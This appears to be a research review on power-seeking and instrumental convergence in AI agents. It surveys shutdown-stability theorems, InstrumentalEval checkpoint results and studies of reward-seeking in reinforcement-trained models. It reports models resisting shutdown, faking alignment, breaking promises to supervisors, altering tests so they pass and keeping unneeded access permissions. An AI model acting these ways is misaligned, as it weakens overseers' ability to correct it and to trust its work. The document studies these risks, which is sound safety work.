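We can't tell which kind of power an agent would prefer without knowing something about its goals. An agent that is easy to please wants protection from the one outcome it considers bad, while one that is hard to please wants a better chance of getting the only outcome it considers good.

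This difficulty mostly disappears for absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No other position is better for an agent, whatever its goals, and near-absolute power is nearly as good. But the agent must still compare trying to gain such power with not trying. If success is worth 1, failure 0 and not trying 0.6, it should try only if its chance of success is above 60%.

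Tarsney therefore expects the thesis to be more predictive for superhuman agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power than for agents in a world like ours, where even the most powerful people can't hope for such power and seeking it is dangerous. A longer horizon gives an agent time to wait and prepare for an opportunity to gain it, and richer experience may improve the agent's chances. Both strengthen Tarsney's positive case, but only when the opportunity is realistic.

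One agent can gain power in this sense without others losing any. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who would each accept any toppings another suggested, so each has absolute power over the pizza. Conflict arises when agents want different things and don't defer to each other. Tarsney doesn't settle when disempowering others would itself be a convergent goal, and he doesn't claim that real AI systems will have anything like random goals.

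### Agents whose goals change

Gallow's bias towards keeping present desires supports goal preservation, one of the oldest items on the list of convergent goals. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, deny that instrumental rationality requires goal preservation. A rational agent takes suitable means to the goals it has, and they argue that an agent doesn't fail to do this by dropping a goal. Someone might still criticize the agent for choosing its goals badly, but that would be a criticism of its ends, and instrumental convergence is supposed to depend only on means.

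Whether this matters in practice depends on how the agent evaluates its future. One reply to the LessWrong post *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* suggests that AI systems may judge all future states by their present values:

E[Σₜ V₀(sₜ)]

Here sₜ is the state at time t and V₀ is how the agent values states now. An agent that judges future states by V₀ has a reason to prevent changes to its goals, like the robot whose goal was clean floors. It would not have this reason if it judged each state by the values it will hold at that time, Vₜ(sₜ).

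Under expected-utility theory, the reply seems stronger for an agent of the first kind. That agent still has its goal when it decides whether to drop it, and dropping it leads to a worse result by the standard of that goal. Southan and colleagues' argument is more convincing for an agent whose goal doesn't extend to what happens after the change. A system whose only goal is to do well at the current step loses nothing if it has a different goal at the next step.

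If an agent judges the future by its present values, its horizon determines how much it loses when its goal changes. Suppose reward is constant and the agent expects its goal to change in 50 steps. The period after the change then accounts for 0.5% of total discounted reward at γ = 0.9, but 61% at γ = 0.99. A longer horizon therefore weakens the timing objection in practice for such agents, but not for agents that will judge each step by the values they have then.

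Continual learning complicates this further, because a learning agent's goals might change many times, mostly through updates to its network rather than its own decisions. The safety question is whether the agent would interfere with those updates. Experience could make it better at foreseeing them, but could also change its goal before the agent has had time to protect it.

### When good behaviour carries over

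Krakovna and Kramar's agent faces a situation that has nothing in common with its training. *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents* (Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna, 2024), by contrast, studies an agent that accepts shutdown and moves to a very similar environment.

Their first result is about nearly optimal agents with a known reward function. Suppose every policy whose return is within ε of the best possible reaches shutdown in at most N steps on average. Then in any similar enough environment, every policy whose return is within ε/2 of the best possible reaches shutdown in at most N + 1 steps on average. Two environments are similar if their states match up so that the same actions bring nearly the same rewards and lead to nearly the same states.

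Gunter and colleagues call the exception *playing dead*. The new environment may contain a state that is like shutdown except that the agent has a tiny chance of escaping at each step. They construct a case in which all nearly optimal agents go to this state and never truly shut down, however small the change to the environment. The theorem therefore requires that no other state resemble shutdown too closely.

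The guarantee is also weaker than it sounds, because an agent can resist shutdown for a while and still meet the definition, as long as it shuts down eventually. Any environment counts as safe in this sense if each step carries a one-in-N chance of shutdown, even if N is so large that the agent would probably run for a very long time first.

Their second result needs no reward function and covers agents with a fixed policy, such as a language model after training. The researchers represent each input by the model's internal activity and prove a limit on how fast the chance of eventually shutting down can fall as inputs and environment drift away from those in testing. The limit is proportional to k(k + 1), where k is roughly the number of steps the agent takes before it shuts down. That product is 110 for k = 10 and 10,100 for k = 100, so with ten times as many steps, the chance of shutting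 down could fall about ninety times as fast under the same small change. The result is therefore less reassuring for long tasks, even if the model doesn't maximize anything.

Richer experience may also weaken the theorem's guarantee. Gunter and colleagues note that more capable models will be better at telling a test from real use. The models' internal activity will then differ more between the two, so the theorem will guarantee less. Developers could at least measure this difference in activity.

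An agent that keeps learning after its release has no fixed policy, so the second result doesn't apply to it directly. The researchers suggest treating everything the agent can change in itself as part of the environment's state. The result then applies, but the number of states becomes enormous, because each adjustable 16-bit number multiplies it by 65,536 (the factor of 16 in their appendix is apparently a slip). Under this approach, an agent that has learned a great deal since its last test is in a different state from the one in which its developers tested it, even if nothing around it has changed.

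## Have reward-trained language models become more power-seeking?

Training on rewards could make a language model more or less inclined to accept shutdown. Researchers can find out which by testing *checkpoints*, saved versions of the same model from different points in its training. Tests of only the finished model can't isolate the effect of reward training. If the model writes a plan to avoid being switched off, it may have learned to do so from reward training, or it may be imitating one of the many characters in its pretraining data who want to stay alive.

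In 2025, Yufei He and colleagues introduced InstrumentalEval, a set of 76 written scenarios, to study whether language models trained by reinforcement learning are more likely to pursue instrumental goals. The scenarios cover avoiding shutdown, breaking into computer systems, self-copying, hiding unwanted behaviour, appearing aligned for strategic reasons, and deception. A second language model scores each reply from 0 to 1 for how clearly it shows the behaviour in question. The *instrumental rate* is the share of replies that score at least 0.5.

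Comparing finished models makes it hard to isolate the effect of reward training, because models trained differently usually also differ in size, data and safety training. Comparing checkpoints of a single model avoids most of this problem.

### One model at sixteen points in its training

In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) ran InstrumentalEval on 16 checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open model with 7 billion parameters. After pretraining, the model went through three stages of training. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trained it to predict the next token in example answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO) then trained it on pairs of replies to make the better one more probable relative to the worse one. Finally, RLVR trained it using automatic checks of its answers. GPT-4o scored the replies, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scored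 them again as a check.

| Checkpoint | Replies GPT-4o flagged, out of 76 | Instrumental rate | Agreement between the two judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 19 | 25.0% | 75.0% |
| After DPO | 29 | 38.2% | 64.5% |
| RLVR step 50 | 29 | 38.2% | 65.8% |
| RLVR step 200 | 35 | 46.1% | 55.3% |
| RLVR step 600 | 24 | 31.6% | 69.7% |
| RLVR step 800 | 17 | 22.4% | 77.6% |
| RLVR step 1,375 | 13 | 17.1% | 82.9% |
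| Final model | 9 | 11.8% | 88.2% |

Alparslan and colleagues report that the rate rises early in RLVR and then falls below its starting point. The fall is clear, but the evidence for a rise during RLVR is weak. RLVR started from the DPO model, whose rate was already 38.2%, so most of the increase over the SFT model came before any reinforcement learning. The nine RLVR checkpoints up to step 450 average 38.0%, almost the same as the DPO model. The peak at step 200 is six replies above the DPO level, and with so many checkpoints, one was likely to come out high by chance. A simpler description is that DPO raised the rate, RLVR barely changed it for several hundred steps, and further RLVR then cut it by more than two thirds.

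The paper's abstract and body give different p-values for the comparison between the SFT model and the final one. For the paired t-test, the p-value is 0.015 in the abstract and 0.009 in the body. For the Wilcoxon test, which doesn't assume a normal distribution, it is 0.03 in the abstract and 0.02 in the body. The difference between the models has the same direction in each case, and in the simple counts. Sixteen scenarios changed category between the two checkpoints, 13 of them from flagged to not flagged. If changes in both directions were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 2% of the time.

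A preliminary test of the 32-billion-parameter version covered only two checkpoints. The model's rate fell from 35.5% after SFT to 22.4% at the end of RLVR. Its rate was higher than the smaller model's at both checkpoints, so although RLVR lowered the rate, more capable models don't necessarily have lower rates.

These results are evidence against the idea that any reinforcement learning makes a language model more power-seeking, but they are much weaker evidence about long horizons. RLVR on mathematics problems gives a model little to gain power over, so the credit assignment argument gives no reason to expect it to reinforce an interest in resources or survival. Alparslan and colleagues suggest that RLVR may have narrowed the model's replies towards the kind of reasoning that earns reward, which would make other kinds of replies less common.

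### How much weight the rates can bear

Agreement between the judges averages 69%, which the paper calls moderate, but the detailed figures suggest that Gemini flagged almost nothing at any checkpoint. At ten of the 16 checkpoints, agreement is exactly 100% minus the rate that GPT-4o found, and at the other six the difference is between one and three replies. The average gap between the two judges' scores is also nearly identical to GPT-4o's average score throughout. This would mean that agreement rose towards the end only because GPT-4o had less to flag. Gemini may have applied a much stricter standard, or something may have gone wrong with its scores. Either way, it provides practically no independent support for the fall that GPT-4o found.

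The researchers also limited replies to 1,024 tokens. OLMo-3-7B-Think writes out its reasoning before it answers, so the limit could cut off a reply before it contained a final plan. If later checkpoints reasoned for longer, as often happens under RLVR, GPT-4o would have received fewer finished plans from them, and the rate could have fallen for that reason. Alparslan and colleagues don't report how many replies reached the limit.

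The scenarios may also suggest the behaviour they are meant to detect. In one, an assistant organizing a conference is asked how it would deal with opponents who plan to attend, and is invited to include steps that people might not notice. In another, an agent is told that its boss cares only about results and may replace it.

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) warns about this kind of cueing in research on whether AI systems scheme, that is, covertly pursue goals their developers don't want. It compares this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. Those researchers were enthusiastic, relied on striking anecdotes and had no clear account of what would count as failure. The psychologist Herbert Terrace had hoped to teach his chimpanzee Nim to sign, but recordings showed him that the trainers had been prompting the signs without realizing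 it.

A language model that writes a covert plan after such a prompt may only be continuing the story it was given, which it could have learned to do from pretraining alone. The prompts can't by themselves explain a change between checkpoints, because every checkpoint got the same ones. But the change might reflect how readily the model goes along with a premise, rather than a weaker tendency to seek power.

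Alparslan and colleagues checked whether the prompts' wording affected the scores. They labelled 41 of the 76 prompts as harmful in tone, and found that this label and two others explained about 15% of the variation in scores. When they removed the pattern in the scores that best predicted harmful wording, the average score at every checkpoint stayed the same to three decimal places. This may not rule out an effect of wording, because the averages would stay the same regardless if the procedure subtracted each checkpoint's average before removing the pattern and added it back afterwards.

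Summerfield and colleagues also separate *propensity*, the tendency to attempt something, from *capability*, the ability to do it. InstrumentalEval measures neither directly, because it scores what a model writes about a situation rather than what the model does in one. A model could describe a plan it would never carry out with real tools. Alparslan and colleagues themselves note that a model could also stop describing such plans without becoming less likely to act on them.

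Finally, the sample of 76 scenarios is small. A study with separate prompts for each model would need about 330 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 25% and 35%. Using the same prompts for both models reduces that number, but a set this small will still miss modest effects.

### Siding with the grader

Other researchers, at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI systems, asked whether reinforcement learning increases *reward-seeking*, which is narrower than power-seeking. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. The *grader* is the automatic process that scores the model's output in training.

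It is hard to measure because a model that tries to please its grader and one that tries to do what its developers intended behave identically whenever the two coincide. The researchers therefore set them against each other. They wrote thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and staff memos, in which the grader prefers one style of code and another party prefers the opposite. They trained one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. The measure is the difference between the copies:

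gap = R(grader wants f, other party wants not-f) − R(grader wants not-f, other party wants f)

R is the share of outputs with feature f, such as double quotation marks instead of single ones. If the model follows the grader, f is common in the first copy and rare in the second, so the gap is positive. If it follows the other party, the gap is negative.

The documents have to cover both the grader and users. In early trials with only one, a model that learned of the grader's preference might infer that users shared it and adopt the style for their sake. The documents also describe only what each party wants, never how AI models respond, so that the model can't copy the behaviour from them.

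The researchers used four checkpoints of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 from a single reinforcement learning run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. They trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, covering three features of coding style and every pairing of four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. On average across 14 coding tests, later checkpoints sided more with the grader against each of the other parties. Pairings without the grader changed comparatively little, which makes it less likely that later checkpoints were just better at remembering the documents.

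A further test involved honesty. The model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but can't complete its coding task without it. The share of runs in which the model broke the promise was:

| Checkpoint | Documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty | Documents with the two preferences reversed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
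| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The belief that the grader rewards finishing roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise in the early checkpoint and raised them nearly 70-fold in the late one. With that belief, the late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time, close to its rate before it had seen any of the documents. So it already behaved as though finishing the task was what counted, and the large change came from teaching it that the grader rewards honesty. A second test, which pressured the model to falsify a report, showed a similar pattern.

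These effects are large, and the experiments used the kind of controls that Summerfield and colleagues had asked for a year earlier. The definition also refers only to how behaviour changes when a belief changes, so it avoids claims about what the model "really wants". The increase was clear on short Python problems and on the promise test, but smaller or uncertain on ethical dilemmas and longer programming exercises. When the researchers instead put information about a grader into the prompt, the early and late checkpoints differed little. They reasoned openly about the grader in 30–32% of transcripts and acted on the information in 39–42%. Højmark and colleagues trust such prompts less because a capable model may recognize them as a test, as models did in some of their transcripts.

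To check the method on models with known leanings, they trained versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, to please either the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, the method identified the right party every time. On the other three tests, it rated the model trained to please users as slightly favoring the grader, perhaps because the original model already leaned that way and the extra training hadn't fully overcome it.

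Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, provided a more independent check. It had trained two open models on coding tasks that they could pass by altering the tests, and both had learned to do so. For one feature of coding style, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned altering tests, so at least gpt-oss-120b seems to have learned something broader than how to alter tests.

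In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, posted on LessWrong on 4 December 2026, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the study on Olmo 3, the model family that Alparslan and colleagues had tested. The post compared checkpoints from before and after RLVR and did not find the effect. This was a course project, and Højmark and colleagues say that their method took a lot of adjustment and that a null result on a new model could reflect a poor setup. Still, the result is consistent with the fall in Olmo's instrumental rate. One possible explanation for the difference from o3 is that reinforcement learning increases reward-seeking mainly where the training tasks give a model something to gain from studying its grader. The experiment with altered tests fits this explanation, but nobody has tested it across these models.

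A model that switches to single quotation marks to please its grader gains no resources and avoids no shutdown, so siding with a grader is not in itself power-seeking. The results matter more for the doubt raised in *Reward is not the optimization target*, because they suggest that ordinary policy-gradient training can sometimes produce a model that acts on its beliefs about reward. If such models become common, a count over reward functions is a better guide to their goals than to those of models that never consider reward.

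How far ahead a reward-seeking model plans depends on why it wants the grader's approval. A model that is trained on separate tasks and values approval for its own sake may care only about its score on the current task. But if it wants approval for some further purpose, such as avoiding retraining or gaining influence later, it must have a goal that extends beyond the task. The gap between the two copies is the same in both cases, and Højmark and colleagues say that their definition doesn't distinguish them. Bostrom's argument, however, requires a long-run goal, which only the second kind of model would have.

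### Why varied training may matter

A trait can spread in reinforcement learning even if the reward never refers to it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) analyses this with the Price equation, which comes from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form, for training that keeps each attempt in proportion to its reward, the equation is:

change in the trait's frequency = Cov(r, z) / average reward

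Here z is 1 if an attempt shows the trait and 0 if it doesn't, and r is the attempt's reward. Cov(r, z) is their covariance, which is positive if attempts that show the trait tend to get higher rewards.

Suppose a coding agent makes half its attempts carefully and half carelessly. Careful attempts succeed 80% of the time and careless ones 40%. The agent mentions its grader in 30% of careful attempts and 10% of careless ones, or 20% overall, but mentioning it doesn't affect success. The average reward is 0.6 and the covariance between mentioning the grader and reward is 0.02, so one round of selection raises the frequency of mentions by 0.02/0.6, or about 3 percentage points. The frequency keeps rising until nearly all attempts are careful, then levels off at 30% because mentions no longer correlate with success. A trait that did improve success would continue to spread after that point.

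In the paper's toy experiment with GRPO, traits correlated with higher reward became more common and traits correlated with lower reward became rarer, even though the reward function stayed the same. A trait that appeared in no attempt could not spread. This makes pretraining somewhat important, because it determines many of the habits that rewards can later strengthen.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at four organisations, develops a more general framework, Trait Selection Decomposition. It is meant to measure which training pressures make a trait more common, so that developers can address the cause of a bad one. Variety in the training tasks may be one such pressure. *Physics of RL*, an essay built around a toy model, proposes that more varied reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge.

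The reasoning is easiest to see in an invented example. A model has 100 rounds of training, divided equally among n kinds of task. For each kind there is a special habit that works only there, and each round on that kind multiplies the habit's odds by 1.5. There is also a general strategy of working out what the grader checks and doing that. It helps less, multiplying its odds by only 1.1, but it gets this boost in every round:

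| Kinds of task | Growth in the odds of each special habit | Growth in the odds of the general strategy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 640 million times | 14,000 times |
| 5 | 3,300 times | 14,000 times |
| 20 | 7.6 times | 14,000 times |

If both start with the same odds, the general strategy comes out ahead once there are at least five kinds of task. If the general strategy starts out a thousand times rarer, it needs at least sixteen. In the more developed toy model in *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking can likewise start out much rarer and still dominate after training if the training is varied enough. The boundary between where it dominates and where it doesn't is close to a straight line when initial rarity and training variety are both plotted on logarithmic scales.

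Toy models like these show that the mechanism could work, but they don't measure how strong it is in practice. In a real network, task-specific habits can also carry over between similar tasks, which would weaken the general strategy's advantage. The argument also applies beyond reward-seeking. A convergent means is by definition useful for many goals, so if getting wider permissions or more computing time helped in most of a model's training environments, variety would favour that habit too. But the habit would have to earn reward in those environments, and it has little chance to do so in tasks like Olmo's mathematics problems.

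### The missing experiment on horizons

None of these studies varies how much of the future counts towards the model's reward during training. Olmo's RLVR checkpoints and the four o3 checkpoints differ instead in how much reinforcement learning the model had received. Højmark and colleagues list this as a limitation, since they relied mostly on short, fairly simple programming tasks and are most concerned about long ones.

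The experiments that do vary the horizon use small environments. In MONA's grid world, for example, agents blocked the camera more often as the researchers lengthened the optimization horizon. Such results confirm that training can reinforce an early step only if credit reaches back to it. We can't infer from them how often a large language model's training offers opportunities worth preparing for, because the designers of small environments build those opportunities in deliberately.

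No published experiment appears to have isolated the effect of horizon length in large language models. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) lists reinforcement learning on longer tasks among the trends whose effect on behaviour the organisation wants to study. It also argues that tests of today's models can't reveal what the next generation will do.

Simply comparing models trained on short tasks with models trained on long ones wouldn't be enough. Long tasks also involve more text, more tools and usually more variety, and variety alone may favour reward-seeking. A cleaner design would keep the tasks the same and change only how far credit reaches. Suppose each session contains two tasks in a row. During the first, the agent can hold on to an access permission that it no longer needs. This costs it 0.05 in reward, but raises its chance of success on the second task from 50%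 to 70%. One version of the model would receive credit for each task separately, and the other would also credit actions in the first task with the reward from the second:

| Training | Average advantage of keeping the permission |
|---|---|
| Credit within each task | −0.05 |
| Credit across both tasks, with discount factor γ per task | −0.05 + 0.2γ |

The arithmetic implies that the first version should learn to give the permission up, and the second should learn to keep it whenever γ is above 0.25. It would be more informative to then test both versions in situations neither had been trained on, such as a request to shut down. If they behaved differently there, the longer horizon would have taught the second version something more general than how to handle permissions.

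The experiment would need a comparison with harmless preparation, such as writing notes for the second task, to distinguish power-seeking from ordinary planning. It would also need to compare versions that were equally good at the tasks. Otherwise, the version with the longer horizon might avoid shutdown more often because it was better at finding ways to do so, even if it was no more inclined to.
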